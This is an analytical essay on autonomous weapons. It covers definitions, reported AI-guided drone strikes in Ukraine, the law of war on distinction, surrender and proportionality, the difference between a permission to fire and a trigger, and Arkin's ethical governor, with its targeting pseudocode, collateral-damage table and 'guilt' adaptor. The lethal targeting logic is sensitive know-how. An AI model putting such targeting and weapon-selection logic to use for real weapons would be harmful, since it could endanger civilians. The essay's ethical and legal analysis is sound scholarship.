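# Building autonomous weapons that can refrain from permitted lethal action

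## Autonomous weapons and the ways of not firing

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have not agreed on an official definition, but the ones in use barely differ. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a Pentagon definition in nearly the same words. Under the December 2025 draft definition from a United Nations group of government experts (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a weapon can still count as autonomous if a person sets the parameters of the target. For example, a gun that its crew has set to look for tanks is still autonomous if the gun finds the particular tank.

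An autonomous weapon need not be intelligent. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area. The entry sorts weapons by how much control a human has. With a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot fire until someone acts; with a human "on the loop", someone can intervene; with a human "out of the loop", the weapon operates on its own once activated. The line between the last two is blurry, because a commander can switch the sentry gun off but reacts far more slowly than the gun does.

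### What exists and what has been used

Navies have had autonomous weapons for more than forty years. Phalanx, the US Navy's radar-guided gun against incoming missiles and aircraft, entered service in 1980. It searches, tracks, fires and checks for a hit with no operator input during the engagement. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that more than twenty other states adopted it, and that such weapons have mostly targeted missiles and military aircraft in places with hardly any civilians. He expects machine learning to extend their use to more kinds of targets and places.

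That may already have started in Ukraine, but according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, AI-enabled systems there typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. In the common arrangement, called "last mile" guidance, a remote pilot picks the target and software steers the drone through the final approach.

Two reported cases go further. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. Once close, they said, it selected its exact target, most likely propane tanks, before it hit a wall and exploded. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous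 Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), describes a Ukrainian test around mid-2024 near the town of Chasiv Yar, in which ten drones cut their communications link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. The test came to light only in June 2026.

The evidence is stronger for the Zaporizhzhia case than for the 2024 test. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had wreckage and an unencrypted computer module, which they say showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise. The only evidence for the 2024 test is a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, which Kyiv has not confirmed.

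Autonomous weapons are also hard to count by looking at hardware. An analysis in Just Security observes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but militaries field them as semi-autonomous purely because of doctrine and policy. A change of orders could quickly increase the number of weapons that count as autonomous.

### One engagement, step by step

Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes Harpy, an Israeli munition that seeks out and attacks air-defence radars. Harpy is a convenient example because its target is simple.

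A crew launches Harpy into a designated area without knowing where any radar is. It circles and searches for radar emissions, which is detection. When it picks one up, it compares the signal with a stored library of hostile radars, which is classification. Engineers call the next step the decision, but the software only checks whether the match reaches a confidence level that people set beforehand. If it does, Harpy dives on the radar. A drone carrying a gun or a bomb would fire or release it at this step. If the radar stops emitting, Harpy aborts.

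A camera-equipped drone follows the same steps, but its classification problem is harder. Its software is trained on many images to recognize objects such as a military truck or a person, and it scores how well the current image matches. A radar signature is fairly good evidence of a radar, but a shape that resembles a rifle is weaker evidence of a fighter.

Before launch, people choose the category of target, build the profile that the sensors will match and set the required confidence, but they do not know which object will eventually fit. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), identifies this as the difficulty, because the surroundings and a general target profile trigger the strike, and the user therefore cannot determine in advance exactly who or what it will hit, or when. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian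 Law*, point out that people can therefore commit to using force much earlier than with an ordinary weapon, based on assumptions about conditions at the time of the attack. If those assumptions turn out to be wrong, either the machine must hold fire or someone must reach it by radio to stop the attack.

### The rules that bear on the shot

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The latest attempt to start negotiating one failed on 21 November 2026, when a UN review conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). So the general law of war applies, and it permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them.

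Its central rule is distinction. Attackers must tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Applying the rule can be as simple as recognising a uniform or a tank in a war between uniformed armies, but it is much harder in a civil war. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a legal article that defends autonomous weapons against their critics, concedes that fighters and civilians in such a war may look the same and carry the same weapons, so the distinction depends on how they use them.

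Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. In an example from the same article, an enemy headquarters has between five and ten civilian staff, and destroying it would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed quadcopter would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The article concludes that the attacker may not use the bomb and should send the quadcopter.

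The bomb kills the cleaner because he is near the target, whereas the quadcopter kills him because it has selected him. The article replies that the attack is a human act directed at the headquarters, and that the machine merely executes a process. Someone who rejects that reply can accept all the numbers and still think the quadcopter breaches the principle of distinction.

Other rules protect enemy fighters themselves. An attacker may not target people who are in their enemy's hands, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or whose wounds or sickness leave them unable to defend themselves, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The test is whether the attacker *should* recognise their condition, which depends on what the attacker can see. An infantryman clearing a trench has to notice things that a pilot overhead could not.

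*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is optimistic that software can recognise surrender, because soldiers signal it with a few known gestures, such as raised hands. A badly wounded soldier may make no gesture, and for such cases the article relies on better sensors and on limits to where commanders send the weapon. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people endanger wounded, sick and surrendering fighters, and may violate the ban on "no quarter", which means fighting so as to leave no survivors. Kokhanovskyy's description of the 2024 test, relayed by Tom's Hardware, gives that warning some support, since he said that there was no connection to the drones and that "everything it sees will be killed."

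Rules of engagement are a military's own orders about when its forces may or must use force. They apply in addition to the law and often permit less than the law does. A commander who wants to keep a town's goodwill, for example, might forbid even legal air strikes on houses there. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the US directive on autonomous weapons requires commanders and operators to comply with both the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement.

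Lawyers disagree about when someone has to apply the legal rules. On the ICRC's view, as Sari presents it, the attack begins at activation, and the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful. Sari objects that the duty to verify a target attaches to a specific thing. Before launch, a user can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but not whether the vehicle the sensor later detects will be a launcher or an ice-cream van. Some of the checking must therefore happen after launch. He seems right about that, whether or not a machine should do the checking. A check after launch is useful only if the weapon can hold fire when the target fails it.

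### An armed man near a house

Suppose a small armed drone is hovering over a village during a war between two uniformed armies. Its camera shows a man with a rifle a few metres from a house. The drone might not fire for any of four quite different reasons.

In a veto, the weapon holds fire because a rule forbids the shot. If the man has put the rifle down and raised his hands, the software classifies his posture as surrender, a coded rule excludes people who surrender, and the weapon stays locked. The rule need not come from the law. If the rules of engagement bar strikes within fifty metres of a dwelling, the drone will hold fire on an enemy soldier in that area even when the law would have allowed it to kill him.

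Suppose instead that it is dusk, and the man is holding something long that could be a rifle or a broom. The software returns a confidence score of 0.7, below the 0.95 its engineers require. The drone abstains, meaning that it holds fire because it has not established that he is a target, rather than because a rule excludes him. The law also treats a person as a civilian where doubt remains. The abstention may be temporary, since another minute of video could raise the score to 0.97, and the drone would then fire.

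A third possibility is that someone has called off the attack. For example, the commander hears of a ceasefire and sends a stop command. The drone's assessment of the man has not changed, and it does not need to represent the commander's reason. It only needs a working link and to be built to stop on command. The drones in the Chasiv Yar test had no link, and Ukrainian officers noticed that the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas.

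Forbearance is not firing although the shot is known to be permitted. The drone would be forbearing if it did not fire even though none of the reasons above applied. In that case, the man wears an enemy uniform and carries a rifle. He is not wounded and has made no sign of surrender. The house is empty, the rules of engagement allow the shot, the score is 0.99 and nobody has called. A human sniper in the same position might let the man go because he is eating his lunch, or because killing him would make no difference, and would not have to justify that choice under the law of war.

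Forbearance is the hard case because it has no obvious place in the machine's design. An engineer can write a veto as a rule and an abstention as a minimum score, and can test both. Forbearance arises only after every check has cleared the weapon to fire, and because that result permits firing without requiring it, something else has to decide. Adding a rule against shooting men who are eating would create another veto, and raising the required score to 0.995 would make the drone abstain more often. Either change may well improve the weapon, but neither would make it hold its fire once it has established that it may shoot.

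Veto and abstention can be mistaken for a choice to refrain from permitted killing, because they often spare people whom the attacker could lawfully have killed. The soldier near the dwelling was a lawful target, and the man at dusk quite possibly was too. Sari considers a design in the Lieber Institute piece that would pass up many lawful shots. Since judging proportionality is widely thought to be beyond current machines, engineers could program the weapon to disengage whenever an attack would call for that judgment, even if the only thing at risk were civilian property. The weapon might look merciful from the ground, but it would never have established that any of those shots was lawful. This design is a very broad veto, because its designers would have ruled out the whole class of attacks in advance.

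An observer on the ground who sees a drone hover while a man walks indoors cannot tell whether it held fire because of a rule, a low score or a stop command, or because its camera never picked him out. One way to find out is to change the conditions, for example by lifting the rule or improving the light, and see whether the drone now fires every time. Another is to read its records, if they show which rules applied, what the score was and what commands came in. After a real attack, there may be no records to read. According to Small Wars Journal, drones operating with little or no data link may leave behind few operator logs or video feeds.

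## The difference between a permission and a trigger

Forbearance is possible only where firing and not firing are both allowed. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, has a compact way of writing this. Let O(x) mean that x is obligatory. In the weak sense, firing is permissible whenever there is no duty to hold fire. That sense is too weak here, because a soldier under a binding order to shoot has a permission of that kind too. A two-sided permission adds that there is no duty to fire either:

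not O(firing) and not O(not firing)

A trigger has the form "if C, fire". C can be long and carefully written, such as "the object is a tank, the confidence score is above 0.95, and no house stands within fifty metres", but the weapon still fires once C holds.

For a given situation, a body of rules returns a set of acceptable acts, while a trigger returns a single act. If the target is surrendering, the set is {hold}. If a soldier is under a binding order to shoot, it is {fire}. Under a two-sided permission, it is {fire, hold}, and something other than the rules has to choose between them. With a trigger, whoever wrote it made that choice in advance.

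A weapon can treat permission to fire as a trigger without exceeding that permission. If the permission covers only lawful targets and the weapon fires at every one of them, an investigator searching its records for violations will find none. Unlike a weapon that can refrain, it never passes up a lawful target.

To say that a machine holds a permission is shorthand, since the law addresses states and people. It means that people, who have the authority to fire or not, have left part of that choice to a step inside the machine.

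### What the law of war leaves open

When the law of war permits an attack, it also permits holding back. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, call this feature of the law "uncontested". The choice whether to attack belongs to the soldier and to others in the chain of command. A commander can remove the soldier's share of that choice by ordering him to fire, but the duty to fire then comes from the order, not from the law of war.

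Shany and Shereshevsky worry that autonomous weapons would change how much force armies use, even if every shot were lawful. Human forces attack only some of the targets they lawfully could, whereas weapons that fire whenever the law allows might constantly attack all of them.

That seems too strong as a prediction about whole wars, because commanders would still decide how many weapons to launch, where and for how long. A force with twenty munitions cannot attack two hundred radars. The claim is more plausible within the area and time in which a weapon is active. A trigger fires on whatever meets its condition, so any restraint has to be exercised before launch or by someone who can still call off the weapon.

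### Whether the law ever forbids killing a lawful target

How far the permission to kill enemy fighters extends is disputed. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC argued that force against people not protected from attack must still not exceed what is "actually necessary" for a legitimate military purpose. It cited a maxim of Jean Pictet, a former ICRC vice-president: do not wound a soldier you can capture, and do not kill one you can put out of action by wounding.

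One of the ICRC's examples is an insurgent commander who leaves his weapons and uniform behind to visit relatives in government-controlled territory. He remains a lawful target, but the police may be able to arrest him. The ICRC accepted that its principle would rarely add anything in large battles between organised armies, and expected it to matter more where a force controls the ground.

Goodman's *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013) reached much the same result by a different legal route, relying on Articles 35 and 41 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 35 prohibits superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering, and Goodman reads it as forbidding manifestly unnecessary killing. Article 41 protects people who are out of the fight, and he reads it as covering fighters who are completely defenceless and at their enemy's mercy.

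In one of Goodman's cases, special forces secure a house and find an enemy commander in the shower with his back to them. They could easily seize him, but they shoot him in the head. In another, an armed fighter is stuck at the bottom of a well without food or a rope, and a platoon that is in no hurry drops three grenades on him. Goodman's rule is narrow. He wrote in a reply to critics on Lawfare that it applies, for example, when capture would be equally effective and would add no risk for the attacker.

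Most published commentary disagreed with Goodman. Schmitt (2013), in *Wound, capture, or kill*, denied that the law imposes any duty to wound or capture rather than kill, although he noted that forces usually prefer capture for practical reasons. Corn, Blank and colleagues, in *Capture Instead of Kill*, accused Goodman of confusing law with policy.

Opinio Juris' *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013) also disputes Goodman's use of a passage by the scholar Meyrowitz. It argues that the passage is about weapons that leave the wounded certain to die after the battle, not about choosing to kill someone the attacker could have captured.

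Hays Parks, a US military lawyer who took part in the ICRC's expert meetings and then withdrew his support, made the most detailed case against the guidance. Sean Watts summarises it in the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities*. Parks defended the traditional view that a person's being a combatant, or taking a direct part in the fighting, establishes the military necessity of attacking them, so the attacker need not establish it again for each shot. He also thought that escalating force gradually would get soldiers killed. He pointed out that even high-velocity rifle rounds often fail to kill, and that a soldier who pauses to consider using less force may be shot first.

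Parks makes a good practical argument against a general duty to use graduated force, but it is much weaker against Goodman's rule, which does not apply when holding back would endanger the attacker. Sparing the man in the shower would not endanger the attacker, because the man is not going to shoot first.

The two camps are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. According to the ICRC, nobody at its expert meetings claimed that attackers must accept extra risk to spare an enemy, or that they may kill where there is manifestly no military necessity. Schmitt would also protect fighters whom their enemy has "effectively captured", which probably covers the man in the shower and perhaps the man in the well.

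Their real disagreement would be over the insurgent visiting his relatives, since nobody has captured him yet. The critics probably describe current law more accurately in that case. Shany and Shereshevsky, who have some sympathy for the ICRC's approach, report that important states and commentators largely rejected it.

If Goodman were right, some cases that look like forbearance would be vetoes, because the shot would be unlawful. His rule would also be hard to program into a drone, because whether it could lawfully kill the insurgent might depend on whether the local police could arrest him, which an overhead camera cannot show. But neither side thinks the law ever requires anyone to kill the man in the well.

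### Weapons free, tight and hold

Air defence already has a system of permissions that commanders widen and narrow. The U.S. Army's manual on air and missile defence (2020) lists three "weapons control statuses", which set the conditions under which units "are permitted to engage" threats. Under *weapons hold*, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on orders from a proper higher authority. Under *weapons tight*, the normal status, it may fire only at targets identified as hostile under the rules of engagement. Under *weapons free*, it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

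A commander can set a status for one type of weapon, one block of airspace or one type of aircraft, so a battery might be free against drones and tight against helicopters. The definitions come from a joint publication that the Pentagon has since replaced with an April 2023 edition, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

Weapons tight and weapons free differ in how they treat unidentified aircraft. Under the Army's criteria, a commander may declare an aircraft hostile because it has begun to attack, appears to be in a position to attack, or is not transmitting the right friendly code. If a missing code is enough, many unidentified aircraft can be declared hostile, and weapons tight becomes more like weapons free.

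None of the three statuses obliges a unit to fire at everything it may fire at. But under the same manual, commanders "must" take whatever action is necessary to protect their forces from air or missile attack, so in self-defence the permission can become an obligation. The order "engage" is ambiguous, since the Army defines it as an order that directs *or* authorises an attack on a designated target. A crew can probably tell from context which the commander means, but a programmer has to choose. If the programmer codes every "engage" as an instruction to launch, the weapon will treat some of the commander's permissions as orders to fire.

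### What sixty seconds are worth

Suppose an air-defence battery is at weapons free. The airspace is closed to civilian traffic, so any aircraft there is either enemy or friendly. An unidentified aircraft is 90 seconds from the base the battery protects. A missile launched when the aircraft is less than 30 seconds away would be too late.

A trigger with the condition "in range and not identified as friendly" fires at 90 seconds. A system with permission to fire has another 60 seconds to broadcast a warning, query the aircraft's transponder again, track whether it turns away or starts a bombing run, and take a second look with a camera as the aircraft comes closer.

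The value of waiting depends on how often the extra minute corrects a mistake and how often it lets an attacker through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 such aircraft are hostile and 20 are friendly aircraft with faulty transponders. Firing at once means firing at all 20 friendly aircraft. Suppose waiting spares 15 of them by revealing that they are friendly, but lets four hostile aircraft through because it leaves no time for a second missile.

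More generally, let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile and q the chance that the extra minute exposes a friendly one. Let d be the added chance that a hostile one gets through, whether because the launch came late or because the second look misled the crew. If F is the cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft and H the cost of a successful attack, waiting is better when

(1 − p) × q × F > p × d × H

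With the numbers above, the condition is 0.15F > 0.04H, so waiting is better as long as a successful attack is less than 3.75 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. If the base houses a thousand people and the aircraft carries a crew of two, the trigger may well be the better choice.

Waiting has no value if q is zero, for instance because the radio is jammed and cloud blocks the camera. It also has no value if the crew will fire at 30 seconds whatever it learns, or if the radar detects the aircraft only at 30 seconds. If the aircraft can release a missile from far away, the crew's last useful chance to fire may have passed before the countdown began.

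If the aircraft is certainly hostile, p is 1 and the left side of the inequality is zero. The formula then gives no reason to wait, because it counts only the harm from mistakes. A commander might still want to give an enemy pilot the chance to turn back. That would be forbearance in the full sense, and the formula would need a separate term for it.

### Whether a permission is only a longer trigger

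An engineer could get the full value of the minute with a better trigger that fires at 30 seconds unless the aircraft has sent a friendly code, answered the warning or turned away. The arithmetic is the same for that trigger as for a system that has a permission and a sensible way of using it.

The objection applies to any system that may fire or hold and has an internal procedure for deciding which. The procedure may be very complicated, but it returns one answer for each complete set of inputs. If C\* is the collection of all such sets for which the answer is "fire", the system behaves exactly like the trigger "if C\*, fire". Adding a random element does not change this, because a random number is another input. Shany and Shereshevsky anticipate this point when they concede that someone might build a weapon that imitates human restraint, but add in a footnote that its acts of restraint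 would themselves be "pre-scripted".

The objection is right about behaviour, but it applies to people as well as machines. If a sniper's brain obeys physical laws, there is presumably a C\* for him too, yet nobody would infer that the law of war obliges him to fire. A permission is a matter of authority, and people with different authority can behave identically. Two bank clerks may both approve every loan even though only one of them has the power to refuse. So the useful question is whether anything in a weapon, or in the arrangements around it, corresponds to that difference in authority.

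A permission may differ from a trigger in that someone can withdraw it without rewriting the system. When an air-defence commander changes the weapons control status from free to tight, every battery in the area may fire in fewer circumstances, though its software is unchanged. The objector can correctly answer that "the status is free" is just one more clause in C\*, but someone outside the machine controls whether that clause holds and can change it for reasons the programmer never considered.

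This matters a great deal for safety, but it does not make the permission two-sided. A sentry gun with an off switch has the same feature, and it fires at everything that meets its condition until someone switches it off. The arrangement also depends on communications. Under the Army's rules, a unit that has lost all contact with higher headquarters continues under the last status it received, and its own commander takes full responsibility for firing or not. An unmanned weapon that loses contact has no commander of its own to take that responsibility.

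A permission and a trigger may also differ in what happens if nobody does anything. The Patriot missile system has an automatic mode in which it can engage targets by itself, and it will launch unless someone intervenes, for example with an "engage hold" order, which stops it from automatically engaging a particular target. Under what the Army calls centralised control, a unit must ask a higher echelon for authorisation before it engages, so it does not launch if no one replies.

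Two weapons could give the same answer to every input their designers tested and still differ in this respect. If the software freezes with the aircraft 45 seconds away, one launches and the other does not. C\* doesn't determine what happens then, because it lists the inputs for which the procedure returns "fire", and a frozen procedure returns nothing. Someone could widen the description to cover the whole machine, including its wiring, and call the result a trigger, but the word would then no longer describe a rule that anyone wrote.

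A permission and a trigger differ in what the weapon does by default, and engineers can test this by cutting the power or the data link. If the default is not to fire, a frozen system also lets a real attack through. This default also doesn't determine what the weapon does when everything is working, and a weapon that holds fire only when something has broken is not exercising restraint.

If people can list in advance the grounds for declining a permitted attack, a programmer can write each one in as an exception, and the result is a trigger with vetoes. Shany and Shereshevsky quote George Orwell's account of the Spanish Civil War, in which he did not shoot at an enemy soldier partly because the man was half-dressed and holding up his trousers as he ran. A committee drawing up a list would be unlikely to include that reason. The U.S. Army likewise tells air-defence commanders that they cannot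 specify the task and purpose for every contingency and should issue a clear statement of intent. The ICRC acknowledges in its guidance that nobody can fix in advance how much force each situation will need.

If nobody can write the list, then C\* exists mathematically but nobody could have adopted it as a rule. This is the best of the replies, because it concerns what a working weapon does with a lawful target in front of it. But it doesn't show that the weapon uses its permission well. A neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on examples, can decline to fire on grounds that nobody listed, and those grounds may be irrelevant, such as glare on the lens. To use a permission well, the weapon would have to decline for reasons that the people responsible for it would accept when they learned of them. Engineers can check this in the cases they think of, but not in the unforeseen cases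 on which the reply depends.

Most proposals for restrained weapons avoid this difficulty by relying on a list of rules. The best-known is Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a module that would check each lethal action against coded rules before the weapon could carry it out.

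## The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed the ethical governor in a three-year project for the US Army that ended in 2009. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes it as an artificial "conscience" that would keep an armed robot within the law of war and its rules of engagement. The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine from running too fast. Arkin's governor similarly restrains the robot's controller, the software that steers, searches and proposes attacks. It sits between the controller and the weapon.

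### How the governor checks an attack

When the controller proposes to fire on a group of soldiers, the governor first gathers the facts, a process Arkin calls evidential reasoning. Software uses the sensor readings, the proposed action and information about the mission to produce short statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It posts these on a "blackboard", a list that the rest of the governor reads, and recomputes them each time the controller proposes an attack.

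Engineers write each rule as a "constraint" that contains a plain-language description, the rule's origin, a switch that turns the constraint on or off, and a logical formula. For example, the formula for a prohibition that protects cultural property is true when the software has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

A long-term store holds the prohibitions from the law of war, and changing them requires two people's permission. A short-term store holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. These include further prohibitions, as well as obligations that define when the robot must fire.

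The constraint interpreter, a small logic program, then compares the facts with the rules. The attack passes if every prohibition is false and at least one obligation is true. Otherwise the interpreter signals the lethality permitter, the gate between the controller and the weapon, to stay shut. The robot continues its mission, and its planning software receives the reason for the block.

An attack that passes goes to the collateral damage estimator, which chooses a weapon and a release point. The estimator starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and checks every release point from which that weapon would work. It discards any point where the blast would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the lowest expected harm. If that harm is too great for the importance of the target, it moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon is acceptable, the governor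 blocks the attack.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, give a version of the whole algorithm that amounts to this:

```
While commanders authorise lethal force, the attack has a military
purpose and someone has accepted responsibility:

    If the software is not sure enough what the target is:
        hold fire

    Else if any prohibition applies:
        hold fire
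        If the target has surrendered or is wounded:
            tell friendly forces to take a prisoner
        Else:
            report and replan

    Else if no obligation to fire applies:
        hold fire and continue the mission

    Else:
        look for a weapon and release point with acceptable harm
        If there is one:
            fire
        Else:
            hold fire and continue the mission
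```

The prototype looks up "acceptable harm" in a table. Military necessity here means the importance of the target, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2 | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| 3 | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| 4 | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
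| 5 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Arkin's team invented these values for the demonstration. Levels 3 and 4 have identical limits, and level 5 allows even high collateral damage. The table records somebody's judgment of proportionality for twenty kinds of case, and the governor only looks up the cell that applies.

### The cemetery and the convoy

The team tested the governor in a robot mission simulator. A drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500 lb GBU-12 bombs flew a set route over two kill zones, the only areas in which it was allowed to attack. The targets had a military necessity rating of 2. The team set the controller to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to block.

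In the first zone, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the controller proposes an attack. The software records that the target has been identified, is a gathering of soldiers, and is inside the kill zone and near a cultural landmark. The landmark triggers the prohibition on attacking cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, trace the scenario to a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In their version, the robot is also obligated to fire on such gatherings, but the prohibition overrides that obligation.

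In the second zone, the drone finds an enemy convoy. A hospital is a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the convoy as a target, and one of the obligations is "Enemy convoys must be engaged", so the estimator searches for a way to attack it.

In the team's hypothetical weapon data, a GBU-12 bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, but it harms civilians within 2,000 feet and damages buildings within 500 feet. A Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and harms civilians within 20 feet. The estimator tries the bomb first. It rejects release points where the blast would damage the hospital or the apartments, and finds one where the bomb would damage neither building but may kill the people in the taxi. The table allows low collateral damage at level 2, so the governor lets the drone drop the bomb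 there.

Hellfires might have spared them if the taxi was more than 20 feet from the blasts. If each missile has an independent 20% chance of destroying the convoy, firing all four would destroy it about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). The estimator never compares this option with the bomb, because it stops at the first weapon that has an acceptable release point. Arkin's team meant the search to follow the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires attackers to try to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible. The search does this when placing each bomb but not when choosing between a bomb and a missile.

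These runs demonstrated the logic. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that the scenarios supplied the relevant information in advance. The drone did not have to distinguish a funeral from a market, or an enemy convoy from a line of civilian trucks. Arkin and colleagues assumed that accurate identification would one day be possible, but acknowledged that in most situations it was beyond the state of the art.

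### Why the governor never takes an optional shot

The governor releases a weapon only if firing is obligatory and no prohibition applies. It therefore always holds fire under a two-sided permission, where the rules allow both firing and not firing.

The ethical governor withholds a shot that the law allows if there is no obligation to fire. It does so because it has a rule against firing without an obligation, so this is a veto rather than forbearance. Once the target is certain enough, no prohibition applies and the expected harm is acceptable, the governor never withholds an obligatory shot. It has no step at which it could determine that firing is permitted, still have both options open, and hold fire.

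Arkin's team deliberately required an obligation before the system could fire, writing that "permissibility alone is inadequate". They wanted every shot to trace back to an obligation that one person wrote and another accepted. Their vocabulary makes this choice easy to miss, because the variable that unlocks the weapon is called "Permission-To-Fire". But when it is true and nobody intervenes, they describe the system in a table as "obligated to fire".

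On one reading, this makes the governor stricter than the law. Unlike a soldier, a governed drone may not attack a lawful target that its orders do not mention. If nobody writes any obligations, it will never fire. Many people might welcome that, since 66% of participants in Arkin's survey for the same project wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers.

But how strict the governor is in practice depends on the obligations. "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is already broad. A commander could write "engage every enemy soldier in the zone", and the drone would then attack every soldier there that it lawfully could, which is the outcome that worries Shany and Shereshevsky.

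On the other reading, the governor cannot exercise discretion. A pilot looking at the convoy might decide that a target worth 2 out of 5 does not justify killing a taxi driver, even if the rules permit it. The governor cannot hold back for that reason, because the harm is acceptable under the table and the obligation requires the attack.

Both readings are right, but the second matters more for whether a machine can hold a permission. Commanders often want to permit an attack without ordering it, as the air-defence statuses do, but they cannot express this in the governor. If they leave the permission out of the list of obligations, the drone never acts on it, and if they enter it as an obligation, the drone fires whenever the other conditions hold.

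Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed a rival protocol with a place for such cases. When an attack is merely not forbidden, one of its rules invites a human operator to carry it out. This preserves the permission, but the operator exercises it instead of the weapon, and the arrangement needs a working radio link.

### The adaptor and its "guilt"

Arkin's team also designed an ethical adaptor, which takes weapons away from a robot that has done more harm than it predicted. After each attack, the adaptor compares the actual damage with the estimator's forecast. If the damage exceeds the forecast by more than a set limit, the adaptor raises a number that the team calls guilt. The team notes that the word does not mean the robot feels anything.

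In their example, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit after forecasting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Two civilians die and the blast badly damages a building. Each death has a weight of 1. Underestimating civilian casualties by one level has a weight of 50, and underestimating damage to buildings by one level has a weight of 25. The adaptor multiplies the total by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance:

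guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The full formula also subtracts a threshold for each robot and adds a term for criticism from operators, but the example leaves both out. The maximum guilt is 100, and 57.75 is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with Hellfires and again kills more civilians than it forecast. Its guilt reaches the maximum, and the adaptor disables every weapon until an operator overrides it or people review the mission, though the robot can still do reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission, so waiting does not restore a weapon.

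The team chose the weights arbitrarily, but their proportions are odd. The two deaths add 1.5 points, while the wrong forecast of casualties adds 37.5. If the estimator had predicted the deaths and the table had allowed them, the adaptor would have added little or no guilt. The multiplier also falls to 0.5 for a highly important mission. The same attack would then add 38.5 points, and the robot could do the same harm three times, rather than twice, before losing all its weapons.

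The adaptor adds to the governor because it can stop a robot from taking shots that are lawful and obligatory. But it does this with another veto, a rule that forbids the weapon once guilt passes a threshold, regardless of who the next target is.

Arkin and colleagues admit that the robot has no separate model of compassion, which some people may consider a serious deficit. They reply that the law of war already contains a good deal of compassion, so a robot that strictly obeys it will show compassion to civilians, the wounded and other noncombatants. This compassion would not extend to a healthy enemy soldier, even one who is eating lunch.

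### The responsibility advisor and overrides

Before a mission, another module, the responsibility advisor, checks the operator's identity and training. The operator chooses from missions that a commander has approved, then reads and accepts each obligation to fire. Next, the advisor displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

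People can override the governor in either direction during the mission. If it has blocked an attack, two authorised people must each send a separate message before the robot can fire, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave this option out, so that the system can err only by not firing. A single operator can stop an attack immediately, without reading an explanation first.

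The governor's truth table treats both overrides as one operation, an "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Taken literally, that would be dangerous. Suppose a civilian walks into view and the governor withdraws permission to fire just before an operator's override arrives to stop the attack. The override would then restore permission. The two-person rule should catch this, but a separate stop signal that can only forbid firing would avoid the problem.

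The operator can show forbearance by stopping an attack. Someone watching the convoy could call off the bomb because of the taxi, or for a reason nobody had thought to write down. This restraint would come from the operator rather than the weapon, and would be possible only while someone was watching and the link worked.

Arkin and colleagues report one test of the advisor, in which an experimenter posed as a new user planning two missions. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for both missions. The test could not show whether reading them changes what operators do, and the team left that question to later experiments.

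### Getting the facts right

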